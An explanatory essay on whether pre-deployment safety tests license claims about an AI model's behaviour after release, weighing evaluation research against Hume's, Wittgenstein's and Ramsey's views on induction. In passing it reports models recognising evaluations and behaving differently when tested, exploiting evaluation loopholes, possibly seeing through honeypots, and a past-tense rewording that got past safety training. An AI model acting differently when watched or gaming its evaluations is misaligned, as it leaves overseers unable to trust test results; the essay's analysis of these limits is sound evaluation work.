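# Can pre-deployment tests justify claims about how an AI system will behave after release?

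## What is inferred when a model passes its safety tests?

A pre-deployment evaluation, or test, is a trial that a developer or an outside examiner runs on an AI model before release to find out what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Deployment is the use of the model, by real users or inside a company, after the decision to release it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat the results as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

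Some tests check for dangerous abilities. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful activities, and try to get the model to perform them. If it can, the developer withholds the model or deals with the risk before releasing it. Other tests examine what a model chooses to do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, gave models the role of research assistant in a simulated AI laboratory and watched for sabotage of safety research. Both kinds of test produce a record of what the model did on a limited number of occasions, from which the developer has to judge how it will behave on a far larger number that nobody has seen yet.

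### Deductive, inductive and licensed inference

A deductive inference is one whose conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. For example, if all of a company's models run on its own servers, and this is one of the company's models, then it runs on the company's servers. But the conclusion contains no information that was not already in the premises, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains.

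An inductive inference uses observed cases to draw a conclusion about unobserved ones, and the conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so they infer that the next piece that looks the same will too. It very likely will, but they can suppose without contradiction that it will poison them.

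An inference can be reasonable even if its conclusion could be false. It is licensed if its premises give good reason to believe the conclusion to a stated degree. Some inductive inferences are licensed and others are not, and their form does not determine which. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences of the same form. The first is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the first, but the second is fragile.

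Norton's explanation is that samples of a chemical element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. The fact about elements justifies the inference, but the conclusion is only likely to be right, because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points. Norton also claims that every induction is justified by local facts and that no universal rule of induction exists. Henderson cites critics who doubt that the theory can do without general rules. The melting-point example shows only that judging an induction requires some knowledge of its subject matter, not just a count of the observed cases, but that is enough here.

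### The argument and its missing premises

A clean record is a series of tests in which the failure that the testers were looking for never occurred. The failure rate of a model is the proportion of uses in which a specified bad behaviour occurs. With these two terms, the reasoning from tests to deployment looks like this in its barest form:

1. The model behaved acceptably in *n* tests.
2. Therefore, its failure rate in deployment will be below *p*.

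Here *n* is the number of tests and *p* is a ceiling that the developer considers acceptable. The step from 1 to 2 is inductive, and Kaur gives a simple example of how badly it can go wrong. Suppose that a model does harm on only one kind of request, which hardly ever appears in the tests but makes up nearly everything users ask after release. The model will probably pass the tests and then fail almost every time it is used.

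Four further premises would rule out cases like this one:

- The sample is large enough that a model with a failure rate of *p* or more would very probably have failed at least once.
- The tests are representative, meaning that their mix of cases matches the mix the model will meet in deployment.
- The deployed system is the one that the developer tested.
- The model does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

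The need for a large enough sample is the most familiar of these. A short series of tests can easily miss a rare failure, and the number of tests needed can be calculated.

Representativeness is harder to ensure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that if a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test correctly, we can predict a similar score on other questions from the same set. Real tasks are not drawn from that set, so predicting performance on them depends on how well the questions represent the tasks.

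The premise that the deployed system is the same as the tested one is easy to overlook, and Kaur does not list it separately among the three conditions for an inference of this kind. Developers usually deploy a model with tools, stored context from earlier sessions, and instructions from whoever builds a product on it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a case in which this premise was not adequately supported. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims against its developer. The reviewers objected, among other things, that it was unclear what the tested system included and what form it might take in deployment once it had tools and accumulated context.

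Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that it is being tested. It threatens the last premise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that over the preceding year some of the most advanced systems recognised evaluations and adjusted their behaviour. Even a large sample with perfectly representative wording can mislead if the model treats it as a test.

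Developers rarely set out the argument this way. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a more typical example: two earlier versions of a model have been used safely for over a year, the new version does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and so the new version is also safe. This may be reasonable, but the benchmark scores may have had little to do with why the earlier versions caused no trouble, and the new version is a different system from the ones with the good history.

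Even with all four premises added, the argument is not deductive. A large, fair sample can still miss the failures by chance, although its size makes that improbable. Adding the premise that the model will behave in deployment exactly as it did in the tests would make the argument deductive, but anyone who could establish that premise would not need the argument. The most a developer can hope for is therefore an inference that the premises license, with the degree of confidence stated. Each of the four premises also needs evidence. For example, the claim that the tests are representative relies on past use as a guide to future use, which is another induction with its own presuppositions.

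Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that if a developer cannot justify its assumptions, one should infer nothing about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. Kaur agrees that a clean test record puts no limit on harm in deployment without some assumption linking testing to deployment, but thinks it is a mistake to dismiss safety benchmarks, because a test of modest size can support a definite claim about common kinds of harm. They disagree mostly about how often anyone can justify the assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be possible for misuse by people, where evaluators need only be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do. They see no way to do it at present for harm that a model might cause on its own initiative.

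### An example

Before replacing the model behind its chatbot, a company might draw 3,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic, have the new model respond in each, and check the responses for serious failures, defined in advance. If it finds none and expects 10 million conversations after release, what would it be justified in believing about the failure rate in those 10 million?

This example is favourable because the company drew the conversations at random, so they fairly represent last month's use. Other questions remain open. Users may ask for different things next month, the company may give the model a web browser in the week of the launch, and the model may notice that it is answering old conversations. Whether 3,000 conversations are enough depends on how rare failures must be for the company to accept them.

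Researchers have tried a similar procedure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking the opening parts of earlier conversations, with identifying details removed, generating the candidate model's next response to each, and auditing the responses. A developer can then predict the rate of misbehaviour before release and check whether the prediction was right by comparing it with what users encounter. The method is hardest to apply to models that use tools, because a faithful replay may require recreating outside systems, such as files or websites, as they were during the original conversation.

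### What one result can prove

Tests can prove some claims about a model. If a model breaks into a computer system during a test, it can break into that system, and this conclusion requires no assumption about sampling. A single serious failure also refutes, by deduction, the claim that the model never fails. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on refutations of this form. But however many tests a model passes, they don't prove that it never fails as long as some cases remain untried.

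Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper limit. Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, then built different supporting software around the same model, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. The low first score therefore did not show that the model lacked the skill. They see a similar imbalance in "honeypots", tests that offer a model an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. A model that takes the chance has revealed something bad about its aims, but one that declines may be harmless or may have recognised the trap.

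A success proves only that the model could do that task in that setting, and inferring a broader skill from it still requires induction. More importantly, release decisions usually depend on the claim that the failure rate is below some ceiling, rather than on a claim that the model "can" or "never" does something. For claims about rates, the contrast is less stark. One failure in 10 million conversations would refute "never" but not "fewer than one in a thousand", and a clean record can support a claim about a rate without proving it. Kaur calculates that when a harm is common enough, a clean record is stronger evidence than a single observed failure.

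### The evaluation gap

Philosophers are not the only people who doubt this inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The report attributes the gap to three limitations.

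Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut that would not help in real work. Good scores can also fail to carry over to actual use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. In a medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 real interactions. Nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around a model's safety training.

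The unsafe medical answers refute any claim that such answers never occur, but we would need to know how many there were to judge a claim about the failure rate. The study of warm models is more informative because the benchmarks missed a large difference. Bengio and colleagues conclude from it that some harms surface only during deployment. That seems too strong, because the study's researchers found the errors by looking for them, and a developer could have done the same before release. The mistake was to assume that the benchmark questions were representative.

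The report also concludes that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025, as more models learned to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. That year, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also treats the link between test results and real-world behaviour as unsolved, and adds that most assessments examine a model in isolation rather than interacting with people or other models.

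### Two questions about justification

Asking whether the company with the 3,000 conversations has good reason for its conclusion is different from asking whether anyone ever has good reason for an inductive conclusion. Hume raised the general question when he argued that any reasoning offered to support the step from past to future either fails or is circular. The philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose view Henderson sets out, compared the two questions to questions about law. We can ask whether a particular act is legal and answer by consulting the law of the land, but Strawson thought it makes no sense to ask whether the law of the land as a whole is legal.

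Answering the general question of whether induction can be justified may do little to show whether a particular set of tests supports a prediction about a model. Even if a philosopher refuted Hume, a developer who had tried a dozen prompts in English would still have no good reason to believe anything about millions of conversations in other languages. If Hume was right, the company's inference lacks the kind of justification he sought, but so does the belief that bread will nourish us. His argument therefore gives no reason to trust the company's tests less than a dozen prompts, or less than a well-run drug trial.

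A good answer to the particular question doesn't settle the general one either. Even if the company showed that its sampling met every accepted standard, a sceptic could still ask why meeting those standards makes a conclusion likely to be true. Strawson held that being reasonable means proportioning belief to evidence, but he allowed that whether induction will continue to succeed is a separate, factual question.

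## Did Wittgenstein show that past tests justify nothing about the future?

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) wrote in his first book that induction has no logical foundation. At face value, that would mean the company with 3,000 clean conversations has learned nothing about the next 10 million. In his later work, however, he described past experience as the kind of thing we call a reason for expecting something. Hume's argument makes both positions easier to judge, because he reached a conclusion similar to Wittgenstein's early one with much less theory.

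### Hume's dilemma

When people reason from observed cases to unobserved ones, Hume thought, they assume that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. Philosophers call this assumption the uniformity of nature. Hume's argument that nothing justifies it has five steps:

1. Every inference from past to future relies on the assumption that nature is uniform.
2. An argument for that assumption would have to be either deductive or inductive.
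3. It cannot be deductive. We can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course, however regular it has been, so no description of the past rules this out.
4. It cannot be inductive. An inductive argument would run that nature has been uniform so far and will therefore remain so, which already relies on the assumption in question.
5. So no argument justifies the assumption, or the inferences that rely on it.

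Suppose the company defends its prediction by noting that its earlier models behaved after release much as they had in tests. That is useful information, but Hume would ask why the earlier match gives any reason to expect another one, and the company could answer only with another inductive argument.

Peter Millican reconstructs Hume's argument in his thesis *Hume, Induction, and Probability* and considers whether probability theory can answer it. He sees "a small ray of hope" there, but concludes that on the whole Hume appears to be right.

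### The argument of the Tractatus

In *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921), Wittgenstein starts from a general theory of inference and concludes that we cannot infer the future. He does not mention circularity. According to the book, the world is made up of facts, the simplest of which are atomic facts. An elementary proposition asserts that one atomic fact exists. Every other proposition is a combination of elementary ones, and its truth or falsehood depends only on theirs.

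For Wittgenstein, one proposition, *B*, follows from another, *A*, if every combination of elementary truths and falsehoods that makes *A* true also makes *B* true. "It is raining" follows from "It is raining and it is cold", because anyone who asserts the longer sentence also asserts the shorter one. We can see this from the two sentences without checking the weather, so he holds that all inference is a priori, or independent of experience. He adds that only the propositions themselves can justify the inference, and that a separate law of inference would be superfluous.

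The next premise is that elementary propositions are independent, meaning that none can contradict or follow from another. Wittgenstein concludes that we cannot infer the existence of one state of affairs from the existence of another, entirely different one.

Wittgenstein recognises only logical necessity, and he denies that any causal connection justifies an inference about the future. We expect a flame to burn us because flames cause burns, but he thinks that doesn't justify the expectation. "Superstition is the belief in the causal nexus", he writes. A model's behaviour in today's tests and its behaviour next month are different states of affairs, so in his view nobody can infer the second from the first, and the same goes for all future events.

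A law of induction would not make the missing connection a logical one. Wittgenstein says that such a law would be a significant proposition, meaning that it would say something about the world and could be false, so it would not belong to logic. He describes induction as assuming the simplest law that fits our experience. If a model has refused every request for a poison recipe, the simplest law is that it always refuses. But logic gives us no reason to expect the simplest course of events, so he says that induction has only a psychological foundation. He calls it a hypothesis that the sun will rise tomorrow, because we do not know whether it will.

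The most doubtful part of this argument is the independence of elementary propositions. Penelope Maddy, in *Wittgenstein on Hinges* (2019), explains that Wittgenstein wanted every combination of elementary propositions to describe a possible situation, which requires them to be independent. But he never gave an example of an elementary proposition. "This point is red" cannot be elementary, because it rules out "This point is blue". Statements about length and velocity have the same problem. He supposed that a full analysis would reveal simpler propositions, but Maddy notes that colours were one of several problems that soon led him to rethink the theory.

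The conclusion about the future survives this difficulty fairly well, because two colours exclude each other only at the same point and time. "The model refused on Monday" neither rules out nor entails "The model will answer on Tuesday". That holds whatever the right theory of elementary propositions is, and Hume would have said the same without one.

### Why a clean record leaves the probability at one half

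A developer might accept all this and say that tests are only meant to make good behaviour probable. The *Tractatus* has a short theory of probability, which we can use to calculate how probable the tests make it.

Wittgenstein defines the probability that proposition *A* gives to proposition *B* by counting the possible combinations of truth and falsehood for the elementary propositions involved. The probability is the number of combinations that make both *A* and *B* true, divided by the number that make *A* true. If *B* follows from *A*, the result is 1, so deduction is the limiting case of probability. Two elementary propositions always give each other a probability of 1/2.

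Now let each test result be an elementary proposition, true if the model behaves acceptably. Four tests have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets of results. The first three tests are clean in only two of these sets. In one of the two the fourth test is clean as well, and in the other it is not. The probability that the fourth test will be clean is therefore 1/2, which is what it was before anyone ran a test. Longer records do no better:

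| Clean tests so far | Possible sets of results, including the next test | Sets that fit the record | Of these, sets with the next test clean | Probability that the next test is clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3,000 | 2 to the power 3,001 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Even if the model had failed all 3,000 tests, the probability that it would pass the next one would still be 1/2.

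Of all the possible sets of results for 10 million conversations, more than 99.99% have a failure rate between 49.9% and 50.1%. Anyone who predicted deployment by treating all these sets as equally likely, which may look like an admission of ignorance, would be almost certain that about half of the conversations would go wrong, whatever the tests had shown.

The result depends on giving every possible set of results the same weight. Cuffaro, in *Wittgenstein on Prior Probabilities*, reports that Wittgenstein's theory heavily influenced the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, but Carnap came to prefer a different weighting. For four tests, it gives equal weight to each possible *number* of failures, from none to four, and divides that weight equally among the sets of results with that number. The set with no failures gets 1/5. Four sets have exactly one failure, so the set in which only the fourth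 test fails gets a quarter of 1/5, or 1/20. After three clean tests, the probability that the fourth will be clean is now 1/5 divided by (1/5 + 1/20), or 4/5. With these weights, past tests do count as evidence. But choosing the weights because they let us learn from experience assumes that experience is worth learning from, which is the assumption Hume wanted a reason for.

### Results that have something in common

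Treating test results as elementary propositions is also an idealisation. "The model refused the request" describes a very complicated event, and two such events may have a lot in common because the same model, with the same training, produced both.

This can change the calculation a lot, even with Wittgenstein's own definition. Suppose a model passes a test if it has a certain general trait, or if that test happens to be easy for it, or both. Let the trait be one elementary proposition and the easiness of each of four tests another, which makes five propositions and 32 combinations. Before any tests, the probability of a pass is 3/4. The model passes the first three tests in 18 of the 32 combinations, and in 17 of those it also passes the fourth. So three passes raise the probability of a fourth to 17/18.

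The 1/2 result therefore holds for outcomes that have nothing in common, and a developer will reply that the outcomes of testing one model do have something in common. This is a good reply, but it makes the substantial assumption that one trait produces the model's good behaviour in all the tests and will still be there in deployment, and counting combinations cannot establish this.

Cuffaro defends Wittgenstein's theory against two critics, and both disputes depend on assumptions of this sort. The first critic, Max Black, objected that nobody can calculate with the theory, because nobody can analyse the statements of science or everyday life into elementary propositions. Cuffaro answers that Wittgenstein was explaining what probability statements mean, not offering a practical method, and that a complete analysis is unnecessary. Wittgenstein's example was an urn with equal numbers of white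 and black balls. He said that drawing white and drawing black are equally probable given everything he knows, including the laws of nature that he assumes as hypotheses. If we assume, for instance, that every ball drawn will be either white or black and never both, this is enough to give "white" a probability of 1/2, however complicated a white ball may be.

G. H. von Wright then asked where the assumed laws come from. If observed frequencies suggest them, he argued, the frequencies determine the probabilities and Wittgenstein's definition is superfluous. Cuffaro replies with Wittgenstein's example of a die that keeps landing on one. We would cut the die open to look for a shifted centre of gravity, and we would want an explanation that agrees with the rest of physics, rather than simply accept a law of nature that this die shows only ones. On this view, observed frequencies are necessary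 for a new hypothesis but not sufficient.

I think that is a fair description of how people treat surprising results, and it applies well to testing. If a model gets a perfect score on a hard safety test, the testers should check whether the scoring program works before they conclude anything about the model.

Cuffaro admits that the theory has gaps. Wittgenstein never says how much evidence it takes to establish a hypothesis or to give one up. He also says almost nothing helpful about purely statistical cases, such as an insurer's estimate that a forty-year-old man who does not smoke has a 0.011 probability of dying. Such cases have no list of equally possible outcomes to count. A chatbot's failure rate is much more like the insurer's figure than like the urn, so the theory has least to offer on the quantity a developer wants to know.

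By the 1930s Wittgenstein was also arguing that an observed frequency does not settle a future one. Cuffaro gives the example of a process that produces 0 for an enormous number of trials and something else from then on. Anyone who stops watching before the change will conclude that it always produces 0. Nelson Goodman later built a related puzzle around the invented colour word "grue". But in the same period Wittgenstein allowed one sense in which a uniform past makes a uniform future probable. He wrote that the probability of a hypothesis depends on how much evidence it would take to make rejecting it profitable. Probability in this sense measures how firmly we hold a belief and what would make us drop it, and has little to do with counting combinations.

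### From "no logical foundation" to "no justification"

Few people would deny that test results fail to imply anything about later use. The conclusion that they justify nothing is much stronger, and it needs a second premise:

1. Past tests do not logically imply anything about future use.
2. Only logical implication can justify a conclusion.
3. Therefore past tests justify no conclusion about future use.

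In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein comes close to stating premise 2. He says that only the propositions themselves can justify an inference, and that there are no grounds for believing that the simplest course of events will happen. He adds that we could know future actions only if causality were an inner necessity, like that of logical deduction. He seems to have thought that knowing the future requires proof, a standard nobody meets.

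Isaiah Berlin (1937), in *Induction and Hypothesis*, calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy. People use the word "knowledge" both for what they deduce and for what they learn by induction, and then suppose that the two activities have the same logical nature, or that one reduces to the other. Because we can demand a logical guarantee for each step of a deduction, they demand one for each step of an induction too, and conclude that nothing else could justify it. Berlin's diagnosis doesn't prove that induction is justified, but it means that anyone who holds premise 2 needs to give a reason for it other than the fact that deductions come with guarantees.

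Premise 2 also has trouble meeting its own standard, because it is neither a truth of logic nor a consequence of premise 1. The early Wittgenstein might not have minded, since he ends the *Tractatus* by calling his own propositions senseless and comparing them to a ladder that the reader should climb and then throw away. A critic who wants to dismiss a company's test results cannot give this reply, because the critic needs the premise to be true.

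The premise would also eliminate distinctions that everyone who works with evidence relies on. Norton's inference about the melting point of bismuth would be no better justified than the one about wax. A record of 3,000 clean conversations would give no more reason to expect good behavior after release than a record of 3,000 disasters. Someone could accept these results, but they are a lot to accept for the sake of a premise with so little support.

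There is a better argument on the sceptic's side, which is that without a logical guarantee we have no assurance that good evidence leads to the truth more often than bad evidence does. I think this is a serious worry. But it is Hume's worry, and the theory of elementary propositions adds nothing to it. (Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who influenced Wittgenstein's later work, accepted that induction has no proof and judged it as a habit instead.)

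### Past experience as a reason

In his remarks on reasons and expectation in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks why people calculate how thick a boiler's walls should be instead of leaving the thickness to chance. He says it is only a fact of experience that boilers made according to these calculations explode less often, and he accepts that a boiler made this way can still explode.

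Wittgenstein still thinks that the past guarantees nothing about the future, but he no longer concludes that we lack reasons for our expectations. When someone asks how past experience can be a reason to expect something, he replies that this sort of statement about the past is simply what we call a reason for expecting it. If they insist that information about the past could never convince them, he asks what they would accept instead. He thinks anyone who denies that these are reasons must be able to say what would have to be true for us to have some.

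He also rejects premise 2 almost explicitly. He says that reasons of this kind neither logically imply what we believe nor approximate logical implication. In the *Tractatus* he had treated deduction as the limiting case of probability, so every other kind of support seemed to fall short of it. Now he treats support from experience as a different kind of support with its own standards. "Sceptic" is therefore a poor name for him here, since he says we constantly have the reasons that a sceptic denies we have.

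His demand is worth making of people who doubt safety tests. Someone who says that no test result could tell us anything about deployment, and who cannot describe any evidence that would, is no longer discussing the tests. Barnett and Thiergart do say what would change their minds, because they list the assumptions that a developer would have to justify.

Wittgenstein does not defend the standards themselves. In his view, saying that a reason makes an event probable means only that it meets a particular standard of good reasons, and adds no further fact that justifies it as a reason. The standard itself "has no grounds". He writes that justification by experience comes to an end somewhere, and that if it did not, it would not be justification.

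### What we do not doubt

He returned to the subject in notes he wrote between late 1949 and his death in April 1951, later published as *On Certainty*. In §287 he writes that a squirrel does not infer by induction that it will need stores next winter as well, and that we likewise need no law of induction to justify our actions or our predictions.

It would be unwise to rely heavily on that one remark. Maddy describes Brian Rogers's research on the manuscripts, which suggests that Wittgenstein was unhappy with much of this material, especially the part that includes §287. He was ill at the time and felt that the treatment kept him from thinking clearly. Still, the remark agrees with what he had already said in the *Investigations*, that nothing could induce him to put his hand into a flame, even though he has burnt himself only in the past.

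In other notes, Wittgenstein discusses propositions that are exempt from doubt. He compares them to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. He also compares them to a river-bed, an image that *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) discusses. In this image, some propositions that look like ordinary claims about the world have hardened and channel the others, as a river-bed channels water. A river-bed can shift over time, so these propositions need not stay exempt forever.

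Testing a model requires certainties like these. A tester who reads the model's replies takes for granted that English words still mean what they meant yesterday. A tester who seriously doubted that could not begin the test, and could not settle the doubt by running another one.

But the claim that a model will behave in deployment as it did in tests is not one of these certainties. People doubt it for particular reasons, such as a difference between the benchmark questions and what users ask, and they can investigate whether the doubt is justified. A developer therefore cannot treat "this model is safe" as being as certain as "fire burns".

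### Can an accepted reason be a bad one?

For centuries physicians treated a patient's recovery after bloodletting as a reason to bleed the next patient. It was a bad reason, even though their community accepted it. An industry could likewise treat high benchmark scores as a reason to expect safe behaviour, even if the scores had little to do with how safely systems behave. If a good reason is just one that meets the accepted standard, it is hard to see how the standard itself could be wrong.

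Wittgenstein's boiler example gives part of an answer, because he grants that thinking has been found to be useful. Boilers have exploded less often since engineers began to calculate instead of going by hunches, or since a second engineer began to check each calculation. So a particular standard can have something in its favour, and we can compare two standards by looking at what happened when people used each. Physicians eventually gave up bloodletting partly because of comparisons like this.

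On this reading, Wittgenstein's statement that the standard has no grounds applies only at the most general level. We can use the record to answer whether calculating beats guessing, but if someone asks why the record should count for anything, we have no further record to cite. This position is sensible, but it does not refute Hume. Wittgenstein describes where our reasons end, but he does not show that we were right to trust them up to that point, because the comparison between calculating and guessing is itself an induction.

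Wittgenstein may never have meant to show that. Maddy reads the *Investigations* as a kind of therapy, in which philosophers stop demanding an answer that would work in every conceivable circumstance and look again at what people do. Her example is a pupil who has learned to add two and then writes 1004 after 1000. No explanation rules out every possible misunderstanding, but teachers manage well enough with more examples and more practice. This seems right about arithmetic lessons, where the methods have worked for a very long time. Looking at what people do is less reassuring when the practice is new and has no long record of working.

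John Cook (1994), in *The Problem of Induction*, a chapter of a book on Wittgenstein, thinks that Wittgenstein's later treatment of induction fails by its own standards. Wittgenstein claimed to dissolve philosophical problems by attending to how we use words, but according to Cook, he "simply invented something" that led to the conclusions he wanted. Cook regards induction as a myth that empiricist philosophers made up. He argues that only someone who believes that nothing really causes anything would think that scientists proceed by collecting instances of a regularity and trusting it more as the instances accumulate.

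I doubt that this is fair to Wittgenstein's boiler example, because his engineers calculate and do not just count the boilers that haven't exploded. Cook also does not answer Hume so easily, since we learn what causes what from past experience, and Hume would ask why the same causes should go on having the same effects. But Cook is right that a count of successes is often a small part of the evidence. Knowing how steel behaves under pressure gives an engineer a reason, beyond the count, to trust an untried boiler. People who test language models usually have much less knowledge of that kind, so they rely more on counting.

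### What each view implies for a passed safety test

On the view in the *Tractatus*, a passed test establishes what the model did on that occasion, but the claim that it will behave well after release remains a hypothesis. The claim that it will behave badly is also a hypothesis, even if the model failed every test. The argument therefore gives a regulator no more reason to stop a release than to allow it. Anyone who concludes from it that the model should not be released must be relying on something else, perhaps that a harmful release would be worse than a needless delay.

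The later Wittgenstein would let the developer offer the passed test as a reason to expect safe behaviour without first refuting Hume. Whether it is a good reason depends on the standards for claims of that kind, which are much less settled for AI models than for boilers. Boilermakers could point to fewer explosions since they began using calculations. A developer who says that passing these tests is what people call a reason to expect safe behaviour should be ready to say how often models that passed such tests went on to behave safely.

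## Why did Ramsey think induction reasonable without a proof?

Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, agreed with Hume that nobody can prove that induction will work. He still thought it reasonable to rely on induction, because it is a habit of mind that mostly leads to true beliefs. If he was right, a developer does not need to prove that induction works before trusting test results, but does need to ask whether trusting results of that kind usually leads to true beliefs.

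Ramsey explained his view mainly in the essay "Truth and Probability", which he wrote in 1926. The essay appears with his notes from 1928 and 1929 on its difficulties in *The Foundations of Mathematics* (1931), a posthumous collection edited by Richard Braithwaite.

### Keynes's weaker kind of proof

The economist John Maynard Keynes had offered a response to Hume in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He held that evidence can stand in a logical relation to a conclusion even when it does not prove it. This relation is strong enough for certainty in a deduction but weaker in a good induction, where its strength determines how firmly a rational person should believe the conclusion. On this view, 3,000 clean conversations support the prediction of a clean next conversation in much the way that premises support a theorem, but less strongly.

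Ramsey doubted that such relations exist. Gerrard (2023), in *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*, describes a 1922 review in which Ramsey asked what the relation could be between "my carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Gerrard points out that Keynes could answer this example because his theory allowed some pairs of propositions to have no probability relation. In 1926 Ramsey chose pairs that ought to be easier, such as "This is red" and "That is blue". He said he could perceive no probability relation between them, and he suspected that nobody else could either, since people agreed so little about what these relations were.

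Ramsey's more important objection was that the premises of a deduction contain its conclusion, but he thought it absurd to say that the premises of an induction *partly* contain its conclusion. Someone can accept that the model passed every test and deny that it will pass the next one without even a slight contradiction, so an induction is not a weak deduction.

Keynes's own theory also depended on an outside assumption, that nature contains a limited variety of independent properties. He hoped this would give a generalisation some definite initial probability, without which repeated successes cannot push its probability towards certainty. Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask which starting degrees of belief are logically justified. If we worked backwards from a real person's opinions, he said, we would find starting degrees of belief that natural selection had produced, with a general preference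 for simpler possibilities. He also considered the equal weights that the *Tractatus* gives to possibilities, but set them aside because they give no support to induction: the probability of passing the next test stays at one half whatever the earlier results.

### Consistency and truth

Ramsey concluded that logic has two parts with different aims. The logic of consistency keeps our beliefs from conflicting. It includes ordinary deduction and, as he showed, the laws of probability. He measured a degree of belief by the odds at which a person would bet. Suppose someone is 70% sure that a model will fail and also 70% sure that it won't. They would pay 70p for a ticket that returns £1 if it fails and another 70p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't, so they would lose 40p whatever happened. Degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability can't lead to a sure loss of this kind.

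But consistency allows many different opinions. After 3,000 clean tests, a person can be 99% sure that the next conversation will go badly without breaking any law of probability. The laws also allow that person to have started with opinions that make clean tests a bad sign. Most people would call this person unreasonable, and Ramsey wanted to explain what they would mean by that.

Ramsey thought that judging whether induction is reasonable is the job of the logic of truth, which he also called human logic. We want our beliefs to agree with the facts as well as with each other, and he thought these two aims can conflict. If a mathematical conjecture is true, the only degree of belief formal logic allows in it is complete certainty, yet a mathematician who has checked many cases without finding a proof may be right to believe it strongly but not completely.

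Ramsey expected Wittgenstein to object that formal logic is the whole of logic, and that inductive logic is either nonsense or part of natural science. He admitted that he found this hard to answer, but thought it would be a pity to stop trying to say anything useful about induction out of deference to authority. He also conceded much of the objection, writing that human logic differs from the natural sciences only in that its problems are more general. It is the study of how often different methods of thinking lead to truth, which we can find out only by looking at the world.

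### How to judge a habit of inference

Ramsey's account of reasonable belief has four steps:

1. Whenever people infer one thing from another, they follow some general rule. Ramsey called any such rule a habit, whether they learned it or were born with it.
2. We can assess a single opinion only as true or false, but we can assess a habit by how often it leads to truth.
3. The best degree of belief for a habit to produce is equal to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth.
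4. An opinion is reasonable if it comes from a habit that is good by this measure.

*Frank Ramsey on induction*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, describes Ramsey's account of an inference as consisting of premises, a conclusion and a rule that leads from one to the other. A deductive rule must always preserve truth, but an inductive rule is meant to extend belief beyond what we have observed, so it is a mistake to fault it for sometimes failing.

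Ramsey gave the example of a man who infers that a toadstool is unwholesome whenever he sees that it is yellow. Given this habit, Ramsey said, the man's degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome should equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. He said this follows from what a degree of belief is.

The man could lose money on bets if his confidence didn't match the frequency. Suppose that 80 out of 100 yellow toadstools are unwholesome. If he is 95% sure each time, he will pay up to 95p for a ticket that returns £1 when the toadstool is unwholesome. Over 100 toadstools he could pay £95 and collect only £80. If he is 60% sure, he will sell the same tickets for 60p each, take in £60 and pay out £80. If he is 80% sure, he will buy or sell at 80p and break even either way. Ramsey thought that, in a sense, we are betting all the time. Anyone who goes to the station,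 for example, is betting that the train will run.

A habit can be as narrow as expecting thunder after lightning, or as wide as concluding, after 99 instances of a generalisation have turned out true, that the 100th will be true as well. Ramsey said that the best degree of belief in the 100th is the proportion of all cases with 99 true instances in which the 100th is also true. This habit sometimes fails. A person climbing a flight of 100 stairs finds another stair above each of the first 99, but none above the 100th. Ramsey gave no figure for the proportion, and it is hard to see how anyone could count all the cases.

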